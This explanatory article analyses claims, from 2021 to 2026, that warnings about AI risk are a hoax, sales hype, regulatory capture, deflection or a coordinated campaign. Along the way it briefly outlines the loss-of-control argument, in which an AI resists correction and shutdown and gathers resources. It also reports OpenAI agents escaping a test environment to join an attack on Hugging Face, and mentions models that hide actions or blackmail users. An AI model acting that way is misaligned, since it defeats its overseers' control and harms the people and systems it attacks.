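# Accusations that concern about AI risk is a hoax or an organised campaign

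## What exactly is being claimed when AI risk is called a hoax?

Since at least 2021, critics have argued that warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) stem not from real danger but from a wish to sell a product, shut out a competitor or distract from a present scandal, or from a well-funded political movement. These critics include politicians, investors, AI developers and academics who study the social effects of technology, and they agree on little else. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and, as Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster*, part of a "sick conspiracy".

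Calling AI risk a hoax means claiming that the people who warn of severe risk do not believe the warning, or invented it for gain. Much of what critics say when they use the word is weaker, or is about something else. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports in its headline that Republicans dismiss the warnings as a "money grab", which could mean that the companies are lying, that they are advertising, or that they want the government to hold back their competitors. Each of these claims would need different evidence to settle it.

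### The warnings

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two main routes by which AI might lead to human extinction. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the subject. One route is accident or misuse, in which somebody uses AI to make a biological or chemical weapon they would otherwise lack the skill to make. To show how little this might take, they cite researchers who used a system built to find medicines to look for harmful chemicals instead, and got thousands of candidate chemical warfare agents.

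The other route is loss of control, and the argument for it has several steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do. Staying switched on and gathering resources will help a capable system reach whatever goal it ends up with, so it will tend to do both. If AI systems can improve their own design, they may quickly overtake human abilities. When the operators notice that the system is pursuing the wrong goal and try to correct it, it resists, and by then it can plan and persuade better than they can. A sceptic can reject any of these steps without accusing anyone of bad faith.

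The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The experts judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated the judgement in August. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, nearly 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack that summer on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, after an escape from their test environment. An escape that people can still end does not meet the report's definition, but it makes loss of control seem less remote.

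Loss of control does not have to mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for outcomes in which people survive but are permanently marginalised. The term "existential risk" usually covers both human extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to use it only for extinction, because most of the public argument is about extinction. Estimates of the odds vary enormously. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, a figure repeated in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

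### Two documents and the people around them

Two texts from 2023 come up constantly in this dispute, and both asked for less than people tend to remember.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, and proposes no law. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Leaders from Meta had not signed. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said the statement was meant to make it easier to voice concern about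 the most severe risks. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said in the press release that the world also had to deal with harm that AI was already doing.

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came two months earlier, on 22 March, and was more demanding. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. This was an appeal for a slowdown, which here means any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development, from a brief pause to a lasting limit. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large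 stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research, but not for a halt to AI research in general. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. Its printed selection of prominent names includes Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no head of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

The companies are only some of the actors involved. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, and several of its large donors fund AI safety work. Advocacy nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute write open letters and talk to legislators. Some election money comes from super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited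 sums on elections but must disclose their donors. The rest is "dark money", which is political spending by groups that need not disclose their donors. A charge against one of these actors isn't necessarily true of the others, though accusers often write as if it were.

### Five accusations

The core of the hoax claim is an accusation of fabrication, that the person who gives the warning does not believe it. Accusers differ on who supposedly benefits. Trump mainly names the Democrats, whom he accused of stoking the panic, while others name the companies.

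A different complaint is that a company publicises the danger of its technology to make the technology look powerful, which benefits the company and its investors. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that anyone who says a product could destroy civilisation also vouches for its power and hence its market value. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out that such publicity also helps companies recruit, and that media companies profit because frightening stories draw readers. The people who advertise the technology in this way may not work for the company. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a technology's power. The Future of Life Institute faced the salesmanship objection within days of its open letter. In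 *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff answered that many leading scientists think human-level AI is achievable and that commercial labs are openly trying to build it, but conceded that they might all be wrong.

The accusation that matters most in Washington is regulatory capture, the claim that *frontier labs use fear of AI to win rules that cost their competitors more than themselves.* The losers would be smaller firms and developers who release their models openly. Regulatory capture means that an industry gets regulation to serve its own interest instead of the public's. David Sacks, an investor and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's admiring *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) reprints the accusation. Luccioni and LaCroix, who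 share little of his politics, think licensing and costly compliance procedures could have this effect, depending on how legislators design them. Capture doesn't require everyone who supports a rule to be cynical. The economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" describes a coalition in which moral campaigners and people who profit support the same rule.

The claim of regulatory capture is also hard to reconcile with one of Trump's own arguments. He asked in a post when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). An accuser cannot consistently claim that a rule would bankrupt the labs and that the labs are using the same rule to get rich.

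*Talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI is doing now.* This deflection supposedly benefits the companies responsible for that harm, because they face less pressure over copyright, surveillance, working conditions or their data centres' use of water and electricity. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attributes to Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two prominent critics of the technology industry, a version in which the concentration of economic and computing power goes unnoticed. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow current ones.

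Swoboda and colleagues set out the deflection accusation as an argument with premises, and found most of the premises poorly supported. They think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the investment boom and the talk of extinction than that the talk caused the boom. The talk also doesn't seem to have pulled legislators away from present harms, since in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. Attention isn't a fixed quantity, and concern about one danger can increase concern about another. The researchers grant that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing about loss of control. Their examples stop in 2024, and Uuk's employer has a stake in the answer, but they seem right that anyone who alleges deflection has to show that attention moved.

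The remaining accusation is coordination, the claim that a funded network stages the alarm so that a campaign passes for the independent judgement of many people. Such a practice would be astroturfing, meaning paid or directed advocacy presented as spontaneous public opinion. On this account, the funders and whatever cause they favour benefit. Sacks has spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, and Basu reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the September 2026 warnings were a "psyop" tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI.

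### What would have to be true

An accuser might need to show any of five things: that the person giving the warning is insincere, that the warning is motivated by gain, that several parties coordinated it, that it affected opinion or policy, or that it is false. The accusations above, as worded, require showing different things from this list.

| Accusation | Insincerity | Motive of gain | Coordination | Effect | Falsity |
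|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Salesmanship | No | Yes | No | Yes, on buyers or investors | No |
| Capture | No | Yes | No | Yes, on rules | No |
| Deflection | No | No | No | Yes, on attention | No |
| Coordination | No | No | Yes | No | No |

As the last column shows, none of the five accusations requires the warning to be false, so proving any of them would not change how dangerous AI is. A locksmith who says that a lock is easy to pick stands to profit from selling a better one, but may still be right about the lock. Someone could even repeat a warning for money, without believing it, and turn out to be right. Equally, a scientist with no stake and no backers can be honestly mistaken.

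Some of the yes-or-no entries need qualification. A charge of fabrication doesn't strictly require a motive, but few people would believe it without one. An accuser who alleges only an attempt at capture doesn't need to show that it had an effect. A campaign might change which side people take, or it might change salience, which is how much the issue matters to them compared with others, and a survey that measures one can miss the other. Deflection can occur whether or not the warning is true, but it is much less objectionable if the future danger is real, because some of the attention given to that danger was then warranted.

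Deflection is also the only one of the five claims that can be true without anyone acting in bad faith. Bristow and colleagues argue that academics and campaigners can serve corporate interests unintentionally just by talking about existential risk.

The pause letter is an example of a warning that was organised but not staged. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, collected signatures from people who had no part in the drafting, and planned the release under an embargo. That is coordination by any ordinary standard, but the staff published this account themselves, nine days after the date on the letter. Coordination becomes astroturfing when the organisers conceal who wrote the text or who paid.

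In at least one place, Sacks accuses people of exaggerating AI risk rather than fabricating it. In May 2025 he called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but objected that people were hyping them to a level for which there was no evidence. That charge is as much about the size of the risks as about Anthropic, so to support it he would have to say what level of worry the evidence justifies.

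### A researcher with a publicist and shares

Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab believes AI may well kill everyone. She hires a publicist to get her on television and owns shares in her employer. Is she part of a hoax?

We are assuming that she believes what she says, so she is not fabricating anything. The publicist and the shares may make an onlooker suspicious, but they are at best indirect evidence about her beliefs.

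Salesmanship is harder to rule out. The shares give her a possible motive, but the charge is true only if she is speaking because of them. One test is whether she would say the same if they were worthless. Another is whether her warning would raise or lower their value. She may gain if viewers conclude that her employer has built something astonishing. If they conclude that the government should shut the lab down, she loses money on the shares as well as what she spent on a publicist. Knowing that she owns shares isn't enough to predict which will happen. A researcher who resigns with a warning, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic in September 2026, gives up a salary, which weakens the suspicion of salesmanship but doesn't make the warning more or less accurate.

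Whether this is regulatory capture depends on what she asks for on air. Telling people to be careful doesn't protect any company from competition, but a licence that only three firms could afford might. If she asked for one, her shares would be worth a closer look, even if she wanted it only for safety.

The researcher's use of a publicist is only weak evidence of coordination, since authors and charities routinely pay for publicity. The evidence would be stronger if a donor were paying the same publicist to promote twenty such researchers who all presented themselves as unconnected. They would then be part of a concealed network, though all of them could still be sincere in their concern.

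Regardless of her character, whether the accusation of deflection is true depends on what the television programme would otherwise have covered, and on whether any legislator dropped a bill on surveillance or copyright to write one about extinction.

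## Who has made the accusation, and how has it changed since 2021?

Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in a February 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, to criticise academics and writers who believed the industry's boasts but drew the opposite moral from them. He accused them of credulity, which doesn't imply that they were lying or that any company had put them up to it.

Other people soon applied the word to other targets. In a podcast episode on Vinsel's essay, Vice used it for predictions that AI will kill everyone, and said that people talk this way "when they're selling something", which puts the blame on the seller. LeCun (2023), then chief AI scientist at Meta, recommended the essay as an "excellent paper" about work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology". He added that such work feeds on the hype of the technology's advocates. But he was an advocate of AI himself,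 and his version gave the industry a reason to discount people who worried about AI.

### 2023: scholars, then investors and developers

On 31 March 2023, three days after the Future of Life Institute released the pause letter, the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR (2023), published a reply by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, and had proposed these themselves. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good parts, and that the letter addressed none of the harms AI systems were already causing: exploited workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

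This is mainly the accusation of deflection, and partly that of salesmanship. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do, lures people into trusting the output, and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine.

Gebru and her co-authors also accused a movement. They traced the letter to longtermism, which they called a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harm. Longtermism, which is popular within effective altruism, is the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. They did not claim that the letter was a hoax or suggest that longtermists were pretending. If anything, they thought longtermists believed too much, including in a future of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people.

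The extinction statement in May made the companies easier to criticise, because critics could now say that the people selling AI were also warning of extinction. In August, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made this argument in Scientific American, in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They wrote that "end-of-days hype" surrounded many AI firms and asked for research on real harm, such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography, instead of "glorified press releases about existential risks". Their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the subject of KPFA's *Hyping AI*, treats promises of ever greater productivity as the same kind of hype.

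Investors and AI developers joined in that same year, for nearly opposite reasons. In a June essay, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm backs AI startups, used Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe the people asking for AI rules. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed in October. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared the manifesto with texts by DAIR and by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction. They found that Andreessen dismisses cautious people as "Luddites" or "communists" and associates their worries with Frankenstein and the Terminator. These labels are more name-calling than an allegation about money, and they could be applied just as well to people with nothing to gain.

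Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. LeCun, posting on X that month, accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Ng's accusation goes further, because a company that creates fear to hold back its rivals does not have to believe in the danger itself. LeCun's employer, Meta, released its models openly, so strict rules on open models might have hurt it.

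### Sacks against Clark

In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes him calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people who were afraid of it.

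Sacks, then still at the White House, responded on 14 October with his accusation of regulatory capture. He added that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

The law behind the quarrel was California's SB 53, which the governor had signed about two weeks earlier. It protects whistleblowers and requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, while OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it". Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic had backed a state law only because Congress had failed to act, and would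 prefer a single federal standard. He argued that AI could carry labels, as food, medicine and aircraft all do. He also thought simple rules now might save AI from restrictive regulation like the nuclear industry's.

A week after Sacks's post, Amodei published a long statement about "inaccurate claims". The most useful part concerned SB 53, which Anthropic supported only after legislators exempted all but the largest developers. This is awkward for Sacks, because the startups he was defending did not have to comply with the law. He could reply that he was complaining about state regulation in general, but then he would need to show that Anthropic caused the rest of it. Much of the statement was conciliatory. Amodei noted that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI plan, and he agreed warmly with Vice President JD Vance.

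Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, notes that Hoffman is a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that by his own account had invested in Anthropic. Rather than raise the investment, Sacks called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", which has no bearing on regulatory capture, and Elon Musk replied "Indeed."

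Within about a week, the accusation had shifted from who would profit from a rule to which political side its supporters were on. Sacks said that the "real issue" was Anthropic's plan to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states such as California. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" and said that the effective altruists and their allies in AI safety had traditionally sided with the left and were angry about losing influence.

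Sacks's charge still had some support outside his party. 404 Media was scathing about him but granted that many of the industry's fiercest critics would agree with half of it. They too think that essays like Clark's make AI companies look more powerful and valuable, and some think the companies then exploit that impression to shape regulation. The outlet objected that Sacks and Musk had found a better way to influence regulation, which was to work for the president. That may well be hypocritical, but it doesn't show that Sacks was wrong about Anthropic.

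### September 2026

On 12 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. Altman and Musk backed him. Musk had previously signed the pause letter and then cheered on Sacks. On 13 September, Stan reported that Trump, who was in Ireland, had called the people who wanted a slowdown a negative force.

The next day he wrote six posts on the subject, by Outlook India's count. RedState's *Trump* (2026) reprinted three in full. He wrote that the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity was a "HOAX", "no different from" the Russia investigation, the Ukraine affair and his two impeachments. He grouped AI warnings with other "HOAXES and SCAMS" and called them wilder than the "Global Warming Scam", but did not directly call them a scam. In another post he wrote that the people who warn about AI and object to data centres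 are the same people who had warned about climate change. He called them "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and said Americans would soon find out whom they were working for, but didn't say who that was.

The remaining posts, quoted in The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026), are angrier. Trump wrote that the "SICK conspiracy" pleased only China, and warned "Traitors, and Leakers". He attributed the whole outcry to America's lead over other countries. He also wrote that Amodei was "now pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", the closest he came to calling a named person insincere.

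The posts contain accusations of fabrication and coordination, but the only support for either is a promise of evidence to come. Trump also claimed that his administration had already stopped Amodei and other AI "people" from doing bad or potentially bad things, and that it had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over their companies. He was dismissing one kind of danger while taking credit for controlling another. This fits awkwardly with the word "hoax", but it isn't strictly a contradiction, since someone can think that robot takeovers are a fantasy and that AI companies need policing.

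Later that day Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang was on stage in Los Angeles at the All-In Summit, the conference of the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. He put Trump on speakerphone for about five minutes in front of thousands of people, according to International Business Times' *Trump Crashes Jensen Huang's Stage Talk*. Trump said again that "the whole thing is a hoax" and called data centres "the oil of the next 20, 25 years". But he also told Huang that "we have to be a little bit careful". *I'm telling you, it's a hoax* (Raj, 2026) includes that remark, but most of the clips leave it out. Trump said that the people raising the alarm were "playing right into the hands of" others who didn't want AI to succeed, possibly "political people, and also China". This is a milder accusation than that morning's claim of a conspiracy, because people who play into someone's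 hands may do so unwittingly.

Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, presents Trump and Huang as allies. They agreed on policy but made different claims about the people who warn about AI risk. Huang said that predictions of the end of the world were "not grounded in science", but he credited Coxon with "great courage" and thought that companies should take whistleblowers seriously. So he considered Coxon sincere but mistaken, which is ordinary disagreement. He did not press the point with Trump. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO takes call from Trump on stage* reports that he agreed Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue.

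Huang had come closer to alleging bad faith the week before, when he discussed alarm over AI and cybersecurity at a Goldman Sachs conference. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem," he said. This is a clear statement of the salesmanship accusation. Huang's own company supplies the chips for the products in question.

Officials at the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, attacked effective altruism instead. "Americanism, not effective altruism," the department posted in mid-September. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Emil Michael, an undersecretary, who called its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Effective altruists were a convenient target. Many work at the frontier labs, and in a 2024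 survey by the movement's online forum, about 70% of respondents leaned left. Respondents were also mostly white, male and young, so opponents could easily portray effective altruists as an out-of-touch elite. Forlini thinks the attacks were meant to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. This is plausible, but as a claim about hidden motives it needs the same sort of evidence as Sacks's claim about Anthropic.

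The longest argument against the movement that week came from Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the US military. In an essay for The Free Press, an American opinion site, he argued that effective altruism was the ideology behind the panic. The Free Press Journal, an unrelated Indian newspaper, summarised him as saying that the movement's adherents are trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, and that their talk of saving humanity can mask self-interest. He cited as a warning Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto entrepreneur who promised to spend his fortune on protecting humanity from existential risk and is now serving 25 years for stealing billions from his customers.

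Bankman-Fried shows how someone can use noble language as cover. But his case is little evidence about Coxon, who left a well-paid job, or about the two Google DeepMind researchers who announced their departures around the same time. One of them, Josh Engels, had gone to a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Sankar's complaint about control is also strange, because a few companies currently control frontier AI, not ordinary Americans. Gebru and her co-authors complained about this in 2023 and blamed the companies.

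### Climate change and COVID

Within hours, conservative broadcasters took up Trump's comparison with climate change and added one with the pandemic. The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'* collects examples. It is a reprint from Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media, so it is better evidence of what prominent hosts said than of how typical they were. Sean Hannity accused Barack Obama on his radio show of urging Democrats to "fearmonger AI" as they had over global warming. Ben Shapiro said on his Daily Wire podcast that the warnings were "pretty redolent of the climate change apocalyptic talk". Laura Ingraham of Fox said they reminded her of "COVID hysteria".

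The comparison combines a claim about people with a claim about predictions. Trump made the first with his "same people" line, but he named no one, so it is hard to test. The best-known warnings that weekend came from Amodei, Altman and Musk, who run AI companies. The second claim is that doomsayers are usually wrong. RedState's columnist argued this in support of Trump, but conceded that climate change was "not entirely a hoax" and that some worries about data centres were legitimate.

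One merit of arguing from past failed predictions is that it doesn't require accusing anyone of bad faith. A fair version would also have to count the warnings that came true and those that came to nothing because people acted on them. The argument works especially badly for extinction, because anyone alive to check the record will find that every prediction of human extinction so far has failed, however large the danger was.

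The chosen examples of false alarm are not very good either. In a later post Trump claimed that nobody had died from climate change. Truthout's *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears* cited in response an estimate from the Lancet Countdown, an international research project, of 546,000 deaths a year from heat over the past decade. That figure covers all deaths from heat, not just those due to warming, a distinction Truthout blurs. But the same researchers found that 84% of recent heatwave days would not have occurred without climate change, so Trump's claim is certainly wrong. Jesse Watters of Fox said of COVID vaccines and global warming that "some people get rich and we all still survive", but millions of people died of COVID.

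Watters's colleague Will Cain cited nuclear power as a precedent. He said that "vested interests" had used fear to set it back by half a century, and that others had used the same tactic with climate change and COVID. Clark had also cited nuclear power, in 2025, as an industry that regulators had treated too harshly. Cain saw this as a reason to ignore frightening talk about AI, while Clark saw it as a reason to pass modest rules before an accident made people demand drastic ones.

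The right was not unanimous. At a debate in Dallas held alongside the Republicans' midterm convention, Joe Allen, formerly of Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, described data centres as incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" that had already broken out and invaded other companies. His opponent, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, reportedly suggested that "psyops from China" were behind the complaints about AI.

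### The accord

On 29 September, two weeks after the posts, Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI with six technology companies, including Anthropic. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described the arrangement as a promise to "self-police" and reported that Trump also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI, so he had not changed his mind about regulation. The accord resembles what Huang had recommended on stage, where he said that companies could slow down by themselves if they felt out of control.

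Still, the document is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities, the kind people usually mean when they warn of a takeover. A president can sign such an accord for show, or to protect against lesser dangers such as hacking. It is harder to see why he would want outside auditors for superintelligence if he thought everyone who worried about it had made the worry up.

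### Who accuses whom

| Accuser | Date | Accused | Main accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinsel | 2021 | Other critics of technology | Salesmanship, without intent |
| Gebru, Bender and co-authors | March 2023 | Future of Life Institute, longtermists | Deflection |
| Bender and Hanna | August 2023 | AI companies | Deflection, salesmanship |
| Andreessen | June 2023 | Campaigners and companies that want AI rules | Capture |
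| Ng | October 2023 | Large technology companies | Capture, fabrication |
| LeCun | October 2023 | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | Capture |
| Sacks | October 2025 | Anthropic, later "Woke AI" | Capture |
| Huang | September 2026 | People who profit from cybersecurity alarm | Salesmanship |
| Trump | September 2026 | Democrats, climate campaigners, Amodei | Fabrication, coordination |
| Sankar | September 2026 | Effective altruists | Coordination |

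Critics added new targets without dropping the old ones, but they did not move steadily from companies to a movement and then to a party. Gebru and her co-authors attacked longtermism in March 2023, before most critics had turned on the companies, and Sacks was already treating the matter as partisan in 2025. In September 2026, Trump accused Amodei, the Democrats and former climate campaigners on a single day.

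The accusers changed more clearly. In 2021 and early 2023 they were mostly academics with no power over the people they criticised. By 2026 they included the president and the leadership of the Pentagon. Trump mentioned the conspiracy and his power over AI companies under criminal law together, so an employee thinking about going public had more to fear from him than from a hostile essay.

The left and right versions of the accusation use similar language. Gebru and her co-authors wrote of "fearmongering", as did Sacks, and both DAIR and Michael called the ideas of people who worry about extinction "dangerous". Both camps also think frontier labs benefit from public fear.

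Gebru, Bender and Hanna disagree with Trump about the technology itself. They think the warnings are wrong because AI doesn't have the abilities the warnings attribute to it. Trump thinks AI will be "Bigger than Oil, Gold, Diamonds, or even the Internet", and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is also hype by the scholars' standards. Anyone persuaded by both versions of the accusation has to decide whether the labs are exaggerating the power of AI or only its danger.

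The two camps also want opposite things from the law. In 2023 DAIR asked for rules that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and would hold them responsible for what their products do. SB 53 is a much weaker transparency law, and Anthropic's support for it was a large part of what provoked Sacks. Oldenburg and Papyshev found the same split when they compared texts by Andreessen and DAIR. Andreessen treats regulation as an obstacle to growth, while DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse a harmful system altogether. The comparison covers only one text from each camp, but Sacks and Bender would probably recognise their own views in it.

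The accusations conflict most sharply over data centres. Critics who allege deflection say that talk of extinction distracts people from real problems, including data centres. Trump wrote that the people who say AI will destroy the world are the same people who object to a data centre in their neighbourhood, and that both complaints belong to one hoax. If he is right, talk of extinction can't be a distraction from data centres, because the same campaign is promoting both complaints.

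## Do AI companies profit from calling their own products dangerous?

In November 2025, some people in Silicon Valley were calling Dario Amodei an alarmist who overstated the risks of AI to help Anthropic's business. He insisted his concerns were genuine. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he said some of his claims "just can be verified now", while others would depend on the future. Anthropic was worth $183 billion at the time. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the company warned prospective shareholders that the kind of technology it sells might endanger humanity, then went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion.

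The warnings clearly did not ruin the company, but it is much harder to tell whether it profited from them. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was up 1,300% on the year before, to $16.3 billion, and investors would have noticed that growth without the warnings.

Warnings about a future catastrophe can also benefit a company without increasing its sales, if they help it avoid laws and complaints about what its products do now.

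### How a warning could sell a product

A company's warning that its product could do great harm works as a sales tactic only if people conclude that the product must be powerful, and some of them then want to buy it, invest in it or work on it. The company must also gain more from these people than it loses from those the warning scares away.

Luccioni and LaCroix base their version of this argument on the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of moral panics. In a typical panic, newspapers and officials denounce a disreputable group they don't belong to, but Luccioni and LaCroix argue that much of the alarm about AI comes from the people who make and sell it. They also think that alarm and hype reinforce each other, because the danger justifies more spending on safer systems and the promised benefits bring in the money. This is a coherent account of how a company could profit, but it is conceptual,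 and only measurement could show that a warning had raised a company's market value.

The argument that danger implies usefulness holds for only some kinds of danger. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, told CBS News that a model able to help make a biological weapon usually has "the same capabilities that the model could use to help make vaccines". A warning about such a model is therefore also a claim that it could help a drug company. Similarly, a model that finds flaws in software can help the owner fix them. However, a warning that a model may resist being shut down, hide what it is doing or blackmail its users describes faults that few businesses want to pay for. So salesmanship explains warnings about misuse fairly well, but it is a poor explanation of warnings about loss of control, which are the ones people usually call a hoax.

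In what Vinsel calls criti-hype, critics spread a company's boast by objecting to it as if it were true. The public then hears someone with no wish to help the company confirm that its product is extraordinarily powerful. This may well be more persuasive than an advertisement, and the company doesn't have to pay for it or even want it.

A company can also profit from being seen as cautious. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, suggest that a good reputation for safety probably makes it easier to attract talented staff and customers. This works only if people think that AI is dangerous and that the company is more careful than its rivals. Anthropic seems to be counting on something like this. It wrote in a draft of its prospectus that building reliable and secure AI is a shared responsibility and that "the market will reward it".

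The companies' published research gives a rough check on whether alarming people is profitable. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful to customers. Three were about whether AI systems seek power. Only one deliberately demonstrated deception or similar bad behaviour, and Delaney and colleagues did not expect the companies' incentives to do such work to grow much. If such demonstrations sold products, we would expect more of them. However, the count stops before some of Anthropic's best-known experiments, and a single alarming result can get more press coverage than many papers on human feedback.

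### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview fits the salesmanship story best. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, saying it was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were meant to find and fix flaws before attackers got similar tools.

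Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million of free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, where a token is a chunk of text that the model processes. These prices were five times those of Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best generally available model.

Glasswing closely fits Huang's remark about creating demand by creating a problem. Anthropic said the model was dangerous, which implied that it was capable, and some of the richest companies in the world got early access to it at a premium price.

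But Anthropic also gave up sales by not offering the model to everyone. A company trying to make as much money as possible from a frightening reputation would presumably let frightened people buy the product. The high price may partly reflect what the model cost to run. A third explanation for the restriction is that Anthropic was short of computing power. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company has admitted underestimating how much it would need. A company in that position might have to ration an expensive model anyway, and it would look better citing danger than admitting a shortage of chips.

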